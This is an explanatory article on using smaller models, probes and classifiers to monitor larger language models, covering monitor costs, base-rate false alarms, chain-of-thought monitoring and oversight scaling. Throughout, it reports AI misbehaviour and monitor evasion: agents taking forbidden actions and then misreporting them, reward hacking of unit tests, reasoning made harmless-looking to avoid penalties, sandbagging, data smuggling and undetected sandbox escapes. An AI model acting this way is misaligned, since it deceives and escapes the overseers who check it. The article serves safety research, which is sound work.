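# Using smaller models to monitor larger models

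## What does it mean for a smaller model to monitor a larger one?

A large language model is a program that calculates what text is likely to follow a given passage. Developers turn such models into chatbots by running that step repeatedly, and into agents by connecting the output to tools. The model writes a command for a tool such as a mail client or a code interpreter, the result is added to the conversation, and the model runs again. Training makes these models likely to refuse harmful requests and stay within their instructions, but it works imperfectly, so several developers add a monitor, a second system that checks the model while people are using it. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats this kind of checking as one part of oversight, alongside audits before a model's release and investigations after an incident.

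A monitor can be as large as the model it checks or far smaller. A small monitor might be a language model a hundredth the size, a classifier with a few thousand parameters, or a piece taken from the monitored model. What it can catch depends heavily on the information it receives, and therefore on what happens inside the larger model.

### From text to activations

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describe each layer as two additions. An attention block moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector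 for "it" can pick up something about the noun that "it" stands for. An MLP block (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add to what was there before:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After ten layers, the vector for a token is the original entry from the lookup table plus what the twenty blocks in those layers have added to it. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

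The weights are the numbers that determine how each block transforms its input. Training sets them, and they stay the same across conversations. A "27B" model has 27 billion weights. Activations are the vectors that the model computes from its input, and they change with every input. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, which comes to 131,072 activation values per token and about 262 million for a 2,000-token conversation.

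Some of a model's activations carry information useful to a safety team. Models sometimes encode a recognisable concept as a direction in the space of activations, and activations further along that direction go with a stronger presence of the concept. Refusal is a well-known case, but Barez and colleagues warn that finding one direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing does not rule out that the model also represents refusal elsewhere. Anyone who tries to keep the representation of refusal while discarding most of the network might therefore lose part of it.

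### What a monitor receives and returns

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by which part of the record it receives, how often it runs, and how it computes a suspicion score. In the paper's tests, the score ranges from 1 to 10. The operator sets a threshold, and a score that reaches it blocks the session or sends it for review.

The record can include the larger model's output (its messages to the user), its actions (the tool calls), its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before answering) and its activations. A black-box monitor uses only text, while a white-box monitor has access to the activations. Which parts of the record a monitor sees can determine whether it is able to detect misconduct. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, ran agents through simulated tasks such as exporting data or granting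 access, in which one fact settled whether an action was allowed. Some agents took the forbidden action and then asked for permission as if they had not yet taken it. When refused, they reported that they had been unable to complete the task. A monitor that saw only the messages would see a routine request and a seemingly conscientious report, but the log of tool calls would show that the agent had already taken the action.

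If a model changes its ethical judgement to please a user, every visible step may look ordinary. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives this as a reason to look beyond the transcript. The model's chain of thought may reveal why the judgement changed, provided that the model writes down what actually drove its answer. Monitoring activations has the advantage that the model does not compose them for a reader.

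### Four arrangements

The most familiar small monitor is a separate language model that reads part of the transcript and follows an instruction, such as to rate how suspicious the latest action is. It needs no access to the monitored model's internals, so a company can use one to monitor a model it rents from someone else. Running costs grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so a monitor a fiftieth of the size costs about a fiftieth as much per token. The total cost also depends on how often the monitor runs and how much it writes. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every message may process the opening lines dozens of times.

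A probe works on the monitored model's activations instead. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and a learned constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. For a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, that takes 4,097 learned numbers. To train the probe, researchers run labelled conversations through the monitored model, save the activations at one layer and fit the coefficients and constant. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses activations from layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, and estimates that probes need about a millionth of the compute that language-model monitors use.

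A linear probe's small size slightly understates the computation it relies on, because the large model has already done most of the work while answering. A shared-trunk monitor also builds on that work, but with more layers of its own. It reuses the monitored model's early layers and adds a few retrained ones. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compared both designs with stand-alone classifiers at detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safety training. Retraining only the final layer beat a separate classifier a quarter of the monitored model's size. A linear probe roughly matched a classifier 2% of the monitored model's size, with almost no extra computation. Both designs require access to the activations while the model runs, so only the developer or someone hosting a model with public weights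 can use them.

Developers might also build a probe on a small model and use it on a large one. Development would then take less compute, because the labelling runs, failed designs and repeated training would all happen on the small model. The operator would still need the large model's activations at run time. The probe would also need some translation between the two models' activation spaces. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that touches it, without changing a model's behaviour. A given position in an activation vector therefore has no fixed meaning across models, and models of different sizes usually have vectors of different lengths. Activation decoders, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have the same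 problem. They are often not small either, since a common design adds a modest set of extra weights to a copy of the monitored model, so each question means running the large model again.

In the remaining arrangement, the monitor is a subnetwork of the model it monitors. A mask, which is a list of zeros and ones, marks which weights, neurons or layers to keep. Researchers already look for similar parts when they study circuits, which Barez and colleagues define as subgraphs of a model's computation. One line of work seeks the smallest set of components that reproduces a given ability on a test set. A monitor made this way would reuse features the large model had already learned and save the computation that the discarded parts required. Making it requires the full weights and enough computing power to search through them. It also assumes that the part of the model that detects trouble is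 small and separable. Research on pruning, which removes weights from a trained network, has some bearing on whether this is true.

### Why anyone wants the monitor to be small

The most obvious reason to use a smaller monitor is cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) notes that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running a service. That research informed the probes Google now uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that Anthropic's first classifiers against jailbreaks raised computing costs by 23.7%, and that a redesigned two-stage system reduced this to about 1%.

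Speed matters because some harm is irreversible, such as an agent sending out stolen data. The probe that Fayyazi and colleagues tested runs after the agent reasons but before it calls a tool, which is early enough to stop the action. It uses about a billionth of the computation of a monitor that reads the chain of thought.

Small systems are also easier to inspect. When Elhage and colleagues set out to reverse-engineer transformers, they started with models of at most two layers and no MLP blocks, while GPT-3 had 96 layers. A monitor with a billion weights is far more complex than those models, so this advantage applies mainly to probes.

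The last reason is trust. A monitor as capable as the model it checks might share that model's faults or, in the worst case, let bad behaviour through on purpose. Researchers in AI control, who design safeguards on the assumption that the monitored model may be working against its developers, therefore use a monitor they consider too weak to scheme. A linear probe is the extreme case, since it only computes a weighted sum and cannot plan. The argument is weaker for a subnetwork, because all its weights come from the monitored model.

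However, a small monitor may not understand what it is checking. If a large model writes a subtle flaw into a program, a monitor that cannot follow the program has little reason to flag it. Such a monitor may also look better than it is because it raises few false alarms. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, the 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3-0.6B was among the worst for missed misbehaviour but raised relatively few false alarms. The much larger Mixtral-8x7B showed the same pattern, so size is only part of the explanation. Probes can also struggle with unfamiliar inputs. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones, and they regard large language models as inherently more robust.

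Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, observes that a model's activations are a fixed function of its input, so an ideal observer with the full input and unlimited computing power would gain nothing from them. A small monitor has far less computing power, and the activations give it the results of a long computation that it could not have carried out itself. Access to a model's internals can therefore partly make up for a monitor's small size. An experiment in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* also suggests this. Qwen3.6-27B, trained to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role, did much better than two larger outside models trained on the same data.

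### Counting the errors

Two rates describe a monitor's performance at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and cannot lower either.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. For example, if three bad sessions score 9, 6 and 4, and four harmless ones score 7, 3, 2 and 1, the bad session scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the observer experiment, the model with access to its own computation averaged 0.907, while the two larger outside models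 averaged 0.684 and 0.647.

An operator has to pick one threshold, though, and a good AUROC guarantees little about how well a monitor performs at that threshold. Gao tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would obey instructions planted by an attacker. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with the threshold set in advance to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the attack succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Many studies therefore report the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate such as 1%.

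Even 1% can be far too high when misbehaviour is rare. Take 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are bad, and a monitor that catches 90% of the bad ones with a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 90 true alarms. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Of 10,089 alarms in all, 0.9% are real. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer networks, and the formula is the same for language models. If π is the share of sessions that are bad, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

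share of alarms that are real = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Better detection barely helps, since catching all 100 bad sessions would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 1%. To make half of the alarms real, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.009%, or 90 false alarms in a million sessions. Certifying a threshold at that level with 95% confidence takes about 33,000 independent harmless sessions, by a bound that Gao gives, and these must come from the same kind of traffic that the monitor will face. The rate must also hold for whole sessions. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of individual checks and runs twenty times per session will flag about 18% of harmless sessions if its errors are independent.

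Published tests tend to hide how far false alarms would outnumber true ones when attacks are rare, because the tests contain many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. At an attack rate of 2%, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 produced about twelve false alarms for every true one.

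The harm done by many false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. Blocking 9,999 innocent users is a serious failure. A cascade instead passes all flagged sessions to a larger monitor, which then processes about 1% of the traffic. One in 112 of those sessions is bad, compared with one in 10,000 across all traffic. The larger monitor never receives the ten bad sessions that scored below the threshold.

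## How well can a smaller model catch misbehaviour by reading what a larger one writes?

In tests from 2025, language models used as monitors caught far more misbehaviour when they could also read the larger model's chain of thought, and a fairly weak monitor was often good enough. The newest models write down less of their reasoning and have more control over what they do write, so monitoring may work less well on them than it did in the 2025 tests.

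### Building a text monitor

A program assembles the monitor's input from a fixed prompt and whichever parts of the session record the operator includes. The prompt describes the agent's task, explains what counts as misbehaviour and asks for a score, often after a short justification. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's then newest model, compares monitors that see only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Monitors that see only the chain of thought are mainly used to measure how much the reasoning reveals on its own. The monitoring system that OpenAI runs on the model reads everything.

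The score means little until the operator has calibrated it. Two monitors with the same prompt can differ widely in how readily they call something suspicious, so a 7 from one may correspond to a 4 from the other. Operators usually run the monitor on a large set of harmless sessions and choose the threshold that gives an acceptable false positive rate. A coarse scale may not allow the rate they want. If 3% of harmless sessions score 9 or more out of 10 and 0.2% score 10, no threshold gives a rate of 1%.

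A prompted monitor relies on what the model already knows about misbehaviour. Developers can also train a small model to reproduce a stronger model's judgements, which is called distillation. This takes more work than prompting, but it lets the small model specialise.

### GPT-4o and a stronger coding agent

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) is the best-known demonstration that a weaker model can catch a stronger one misbehaving by reading what it writes. The researchers used GPT-4o to monitor an OpenAI reasoning model during training. The model was from the same family as o1 and o3-mini but better than both at hard reasoning. Its task was to add features to a code repository until all the unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) passed. The researchers were looking for reward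 hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a flaw in the set-up instead of doing the task.

During training the agent found two hacks that worked almost everywhere. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that made the testing software skip the tests. Both left recognisable strings in the code, so the researchers could find nearly every instance with a simple text search and use the results as an answer key. They gave GPT-4o the same prompt with and without the agent's chain of thought.

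| What GPT-4o received | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both hacks together | Share of alarms that matched the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Reading the chain of thought cut the share of hacks that GPT-4o missed from 40% to 5%. The share of its alarms that matched the answer key barely changed, so it was not simply flagging more of everything. The last column probably understates its precision, because the prompt asked about any kind of cheating but the answer key covered only two hacks, so a correct alarm about a third kind would count as false.

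GPT-4o also flagged rarer tricks that worked on single problems. The agent sometimes wrote placeholder functions where test coverage was poor, and sometimes decompiled a leftover file that contained the reference solution. Nobody knows how many such tricks the monitor missed, since no text search could find them all. Baker and colleagues report only that they came across few it had not flagged.

The agent often stated its plan in its chain of thought, for instance writing that a real fix looked hard and that it could make the check always return true. Understanding that remark takes much less programming skill than working out from the code alone that a function somewhere upstream now does nothing. The chain of thought is useful to small monitors mainly because it can spare them this harder analysis. GPT-4o-mini, which is even weaker at programming, caught fewer hacks but still an appreciable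 number.

### Reasoning that a model cannot do without

The agent in that experiment had no particular reason to hide anything. Google DeepMind ran a harder test, in which a model had to solve difficult science questions while disguising its reasoning as work in another subject, for example by making physics look like chemistry. In August 2025, researchers repeated the test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o as the monitored models. They kept only the 152 questions on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better when it could reason in writing, so that skipping the reasoning would make it less accurate.

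None of the three models could evade the monitors without getting many more answers wrong. OpenAI's o3, the best of the OpenAI monitors reported, reached an AUROC of 0.943, and even GPT-4o-mini reached 0.822 against the most effective disguise instructions. In these tests, the models reasoned in their ordinary reply. When a model used its dedicated reasoning mode instead, it usually began by stating its plan to disguise the work, and the monitors caught it almost every time.

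The test may overstate the monitors' ability, because the disguise instructions had been tuned for an older Google model, not for the three models tested. The monitors also raised false alarms when subjects overlapped, as when a biologist's method involves chemicals. The more lasting result is that detection depended on the model needing to write out its steps to solve a problem, because the monitor could then read them. The monitor loses that advantage if the model can solve the problem without writing.

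### Measuring how much the reasoning reveals

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) turned these scattered experiments into a standard measurement. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of an agent's behaviour. This depends on both models, because the agent has to reveal the relevant information and the monitor has to understand it. Its test suite has 13 evaluations of three kinds.

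Intervention evaluations change one thing about the agent's situation, such as adding a hint to an exam question, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Process evaluations use problems with few routes to a solution, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve, and test whether the monitor can identify the route the agent took. Outcome-property evaluations require the monitor to predict whether the agent did something that researchers can verify independently, such as cheating on a coding task.

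The score for all three is called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag, or one minus the false positive rate. A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and clears 80% of harmless ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because its true negative rate is 0, and one that flags cases at random cannot score above 0.25. Models are easier to compare on this metric because it does not depend on how common misbehaviour is. For the same reason, the score is a poor guide to how many false alarms a monitor will raise. A monitor with 95% on both rates would score 0.90, but in the earlier example of a million sessions with 100 bad ones, it would raise 95 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones.

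Intervention evaluations need a correction, because an agent may choose the hinted answer without having used the hint. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe how OpenAI handles this. They run each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without. If p₁ and p₀ are the shares of runs that show the target behaviour in the two conditions, then

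total effect = p₁ − p₀

and the metric uses the ratio (p₁ − p₀) / p₁. Suppose an agent gives the hinted answer in 24 of 30 runs with the hint and in 6 of 30 without it. The total effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the ratio is 0.75. Roughly a quarter of the hinted answers would have occurred anyway, and a monitor should not lose marks for failing to find the hint's influence in those.

Chance can still distort the result. If a hint has no effect, about half the problems will still appear to show a positive effect in a small sample. Guan and colleagues therefore use 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. This correction changed one of OpenAI's own findings. Late in its training, a model had appeared to become harder to monitor for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) because it had mostly stopped sandbagging, and the monitor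 was being penalised for failing to detect sandbagging that hadn't occurred.

Guan and colleagues also distinguish monitorability from faithfulness, the extent to which a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. An agent doing long multiplication may leave out the step 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow the reasoning. Faithfulness is hard to measure and often poor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Some omissions matter less than others, because a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them.

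### What more computation buys

OpenAI found that reading the chain of thought worked better than reading only actions and outputs in almost every setting, and that models which reasoned at greater length were easier to monitor. One exception was Scruples, on which monitors did very poorly. It is a set of moral judgements in which the agent may change its verdict to suit the user.

In one experiment with GPT-5 Thinking as the agent, larger and more capable monitors did better, and reasoning monitors improved when they had more time to think. In a second experiment, with o4-mini as the agent, extra thinking by the monitor helped more when it could read the agent's chain of thought than when it saw only actions. A small monitor can therefore partly compensate for its size by reasoning longer, provided it can read the agent's reasoning. Longer reasoning also reduces its cost advantage, since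 a monitor a fiftieth of the agent's size that writes fifty times as much text costs about as much to run.

A developer can also try to make the agent itself easier to monitor. OpenAI trained a family of models that spanned a hundredfold range of compute for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, on general text. At the same level of ability, a smaller model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. The researchers attribute this to the larger model doing more computation for each token, so that more of its thinking can take place in its activations. Choosing the smaller model requires extra computation and sometimes sacrifices a little capability, which they call a monitorability tax. The evidence is somewhat thin because they trained each model only once and one of the sizes fell well off the trend.

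A cheaper option is to question the agent afterwards. The operator keeps the session open, asks whether the agent did anything improper, and also gives the monitor the new chain of thought. This improved detection, most of all for agents that had reasoned briefly the first time. Detection improved less when the monitor saw only the agent's answer, which suggests that the agents were less candid in their replies than in their reasoning.

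### Why penalising the reasoning backfires

If a developer uses a monitor to penalise plans to cheat in the chain of thought during training, the model can stop writing those plans but still cheat, because the penalty applies to the text.

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Suppose that, in 100 attempts at a coding task, a model solves the problem properly in 10, cheats and mentions it in its reasoning in 30, cheats without mentioning it in 5, and fails in the rest. If the developer rewards every attempt that passes the tests, 35 of the 45 rewarded attempts are cheats, and a monitor that reads the reasoning can detect 30 of them. If the developer instead withholds the reward whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, only the 10 honest solutions and the 5 silent cheats are rewarded. Cheating falls from 78% of rewarded attempts to 33%,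 but the monitor can't detect any of the cheats that are still rewarded. Further training makes both kinds of attempt more likely, and if honest solutions are hard to find and silent cheating is easy, the silent cheats may come to dominate.

Baker and colleagues saw much the same pattern in a real training run. They used a less advanced agent that could edit the tests, although it was told not to, and counted a solution as cheating if it passed only with the edited tests. Without a penalty, the agent cheated more and more, and by late in training a GPT-4o monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost every case. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the agent at first became more capable and cheated no more than before. With further training, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept cheating at a substantial rate. The number of alarms is a poor guide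 here because it falls whether the agent stops cheating or just stops revealing it in its reasoning.

The pressure need not be deliberate. A company that shows the chain of thought to users may train it to comply with content rules, and one that wants lower costs may reward shorter reasoning. Even if developers repair only the flaws that the monitor exposed, training might over time favour hacks that it cannot find, although Baker and colleagues had seen no sign of this. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds a badly specified reward as another cause. Its conclusion also mentions that the chain of thought may be accidentally exposed to the system that grades answers, and that training on the graded answer may affect the ungraded reasoning because the same weights produce both.

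Guan and colleagues say OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought. Users can see a summary written by a second model, so the original doesn't have to follow content rules. This helps the developer's own monitor more than anyone else's. OpenAI reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra through the interface available to users, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

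### The decline in legible reasoning

Until 2026, a second reason for confidence was that models were bad at controlling their own reasoning. OpenAI had found that they often failed to follow even simple instructions about their chain of thought, such as avoiding a certain word, so they probably could not keep a plan out of it either. Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and further training after the first stage reduced it.

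GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, broke with this pattern. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI told it not to think about the question it was answering, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer. This kind of control is only an indirect warning that a model's reasoning may be hard to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), a comparison of 12 models, found that the link between control and monitorability varied with the kind of instruction and the kind of evaluation.

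However, direct measurements support the same conclusion. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought revealed less than Sol's for most lengths, and monitors that read everything also did worse on Astra. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. Much of it disappeared at greater lengths, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them.

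Monitors that saw only actions scored higher on Astra than on Sol. In one task, both models smuggled the same confidential figures out in a document. Sol hid them in acrostics and image captions, whereas Astra usually put them in conspicuous blocks of encoded text. Astra also tried to hide the data and was easier to catch because it did so less well, so the higher scores are less reassuring than they seem.

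OpenAI also ran tests in which it told Astra to misbehave:

- Astra attacked a decoy server on instruction. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack when the prompt did not mention monitoring. Once Astra knew that such a monitor existed, it wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, although nobody had asked Astra to evade it. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught them all.
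- Astra deliberately answered questions about dangerous knowledge incorrectly while trying to avoid detection. The reasoning-only monitor caught fewer than 11% of these answers, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. Adding the actions did not solve the problem. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which reads the full record, caught almost none from either model, since a deliberate wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer.
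- Astra secretly solved mathematics problems, hard enough to require written reasoning, during a programming job. A monitor with the full record detected this every time.

The mathematics result suggests that Astra cannot yet conceal long reasoning inside text about something else. Monitors therefore remain most useful against misconduct that requires long reasoning. They offer less protection as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it down, and that ability is growing quickly. In the UK institute's tests for the system card, Astra had a 50% success rate without written reasoning on competition mathematics problems rated at 30.9 minutes of human work. Sol had the same success rate on problems rated at 3.6 minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

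By December the institute had a longer record, and its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, the estimate for mathematics done without writing it out was now about 40 minutes for Astra, compared with at most 6 for the earlier models tested. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

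The same report covers monitors that see only actions. The institute told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

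Reading more text does not always help, either. Exame reports that in a simulated security test by the institute, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. The reverse happened with GPT-4o in 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra may have missed more violations because the reasoning contained plausible justifications for them, but OpenAI has published neither an explanation nor the number of transcripts, so the result is hard to generalise from. Even so, operators should test a monitor with and without the chain of thought before relying on it.

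The cause of the decline is uncertain. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) mentions press reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before each token. OpenAI had not categorically confirmed this. The problem extends beyond OpenAI, since Anthropic has raised similar concerns and Google DeepMind has called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish regular figures, including how much the chain of thought improves a monitor that already sees the actions. If that improvement shrinks towards zero, there is less reason to use small monitors that depend on stated intentions.

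Nearly all the 2026 evidence comes from large monitors. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes one frontier agent monitoring another as typical. A smaller monitor would lack the same evidence and be less able to work out what an action means.

### Training a small monitor to judge actions

One response is to stop relying on the chain of thought and train a small model to judge actions well. Researchers did this in 2026, training the open model Qwen3.5-27B to detect scheming, which they defined as the pursuit of an unauthorised goal combined with active concealment.

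The researchers began with up to 8,700 labelled transcripts, most of them from simulated sabotage, and removed the agents' reasoning. They gave each transcript to a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with a long specification of what scheming looks like. The model had to list its observations, give the best innocent and the best guilty explanation, and then assign a score. When its score contradicted the known label, it tried again with guidance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the written judgements, and the researchers kept only the best one for each transcript, provided it was good enough.

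Qwen learned to produce the same kind of judgement from the transcript and a short prompt, without the specification. This step gave most of the improvement. A further round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded well-calibrated scores, added a little.

The researchers tested the trained Qwen model on six datasets that they had not used in training. They measured AUROC only at false positive rates up to 20%, because a monitor that does well only at higher rates is of little use. The model beat three small commercial models that were given only a prompt (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5) and cost less to run on each transcript. It also beat its teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Larger prompted models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were more accurate but cost considerably more.

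That makes a trained small model a reasonable first stage in a cascade. It is less suited to working alone, since most of its alarms in ordinary traffic would be false. The test transcripts also came from simulations, where sabotage may be more obvious than in practice.

The largest gains on unfamiliar datasets came from adding the training transcripts that differed most from the original ones, such as those showing covert sabotage of code or long command-line sessions. More data also helped, with diminishing returns. It helped small models more than large ones, so good examples can partly make up for a model's smaller size. But in each of the four model families the researchers compared, the larger monitor still did better than the smaller one after the same training.

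## How far behind can a monitor be before it stops working?

How far behind a monitor can be depends on what it has to detect, so no fixed capability gap separates monitors that work from those that fail. Monitors often identify the decisive action but classify it as harmless. Adding a second monitor helps less than one might expect, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Checking and doing

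The usual argument for letting a weaker system oversee a stronger one is that checking an answer takes less skill than producing it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku, where solving a puzzle takes many attempts but checking a finished grid is trivial. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, called "evaluation is easier than generation" a very general principle and applied it to alignment research.

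A model can also learn to check answers without learning to produce them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model can become a verifier while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by at most a constant factor. The paper's experiment used Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, and Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is much easier than finding one.

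Monitoring is harder than checking a sudoku, where the checker has a complete answer and knows all the rules. A monitor gets a record of a session, with no specific claim to check, and has to decide whether anything in it is wrong. Suppose an agent has hidden a backdoor in a program, so that one particular input makes the program misbehave. Anyone given that input can confirm the problem in seconds by running the program. Without it, the monitor has to consider every input the program might receive, and the agent has no reason to reveal the right one.

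In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that people struggle to find subtle bugs in a large code base, but can much more easily judge whether a bug that another model points out is real. That supports giving the overseer an assistant, because a small monitor working alone has to find the bug itself.

A monitor must also recognise that what it found is harmful, which depends on what the user wanted. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that for coding agents, verifying solutions has become harder than generating them, partly because users never fully specify their intent. Checking isn't always easier in simpler tasks either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses earlier work that found no gap between checking and answering on one set of factual questions, and other work that found models were better at answering than at checking.

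In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, monitors failed both by overlooking what an agent did and by not recognising it as suspicious. The agent received a main software task and a short, unrelated side task. The monitor knew only about the main task and estimated the probability that the agent had done something else. In one session, the agent downloaded and ran a tool that searches a computer for security holes. GPT-4 Turbo overlooked this and gave a probability of zero. GPT-4o noticed when an agent ran the same tool, but reasoned that it could be part of the main task. METR found that all but the weakest monitors were generally good at recounting what had happened, but that failing to treat it as suspicious was relatively common.

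### Measuring the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to work out how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an attacker, and give each model a separate score for each role. The scores are Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

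chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's score − overseer's score) / 400))

An overseer with the same score as the model it monitors wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

These scores measure skill at one game. For general capability, Engels and colleagues use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They expect skill at a game to depend on general capability, g, in three stages:

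- If g is below some level g₁, the model can't really play, and its score stays at a minimum, s₁.
- If g is between g₁ and a higher level g₂, its score is s₁ + α(g − g₁), a straight line with slope α.
- If g is above g₂, the model has mastered the game and its score stays at s₁ + α(g₂ − g₁).

The slope α shows how much a gain in general capability improves play. If α is 0.5, a model gains 50 points in the game for every 100 it gains in general capability. All three stages appeared in a simple counting game with a known best strategy. For the oversight games, the researchers used a statistical test to decide how many stages the data justified.

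| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general capability | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one hidden opponent | Both sides improve, the overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The overseer improves, the debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Both sides improve, the attacker much faster | 10.0% |
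| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | The overseer improves, the attacker hardly at all | 9.4% |

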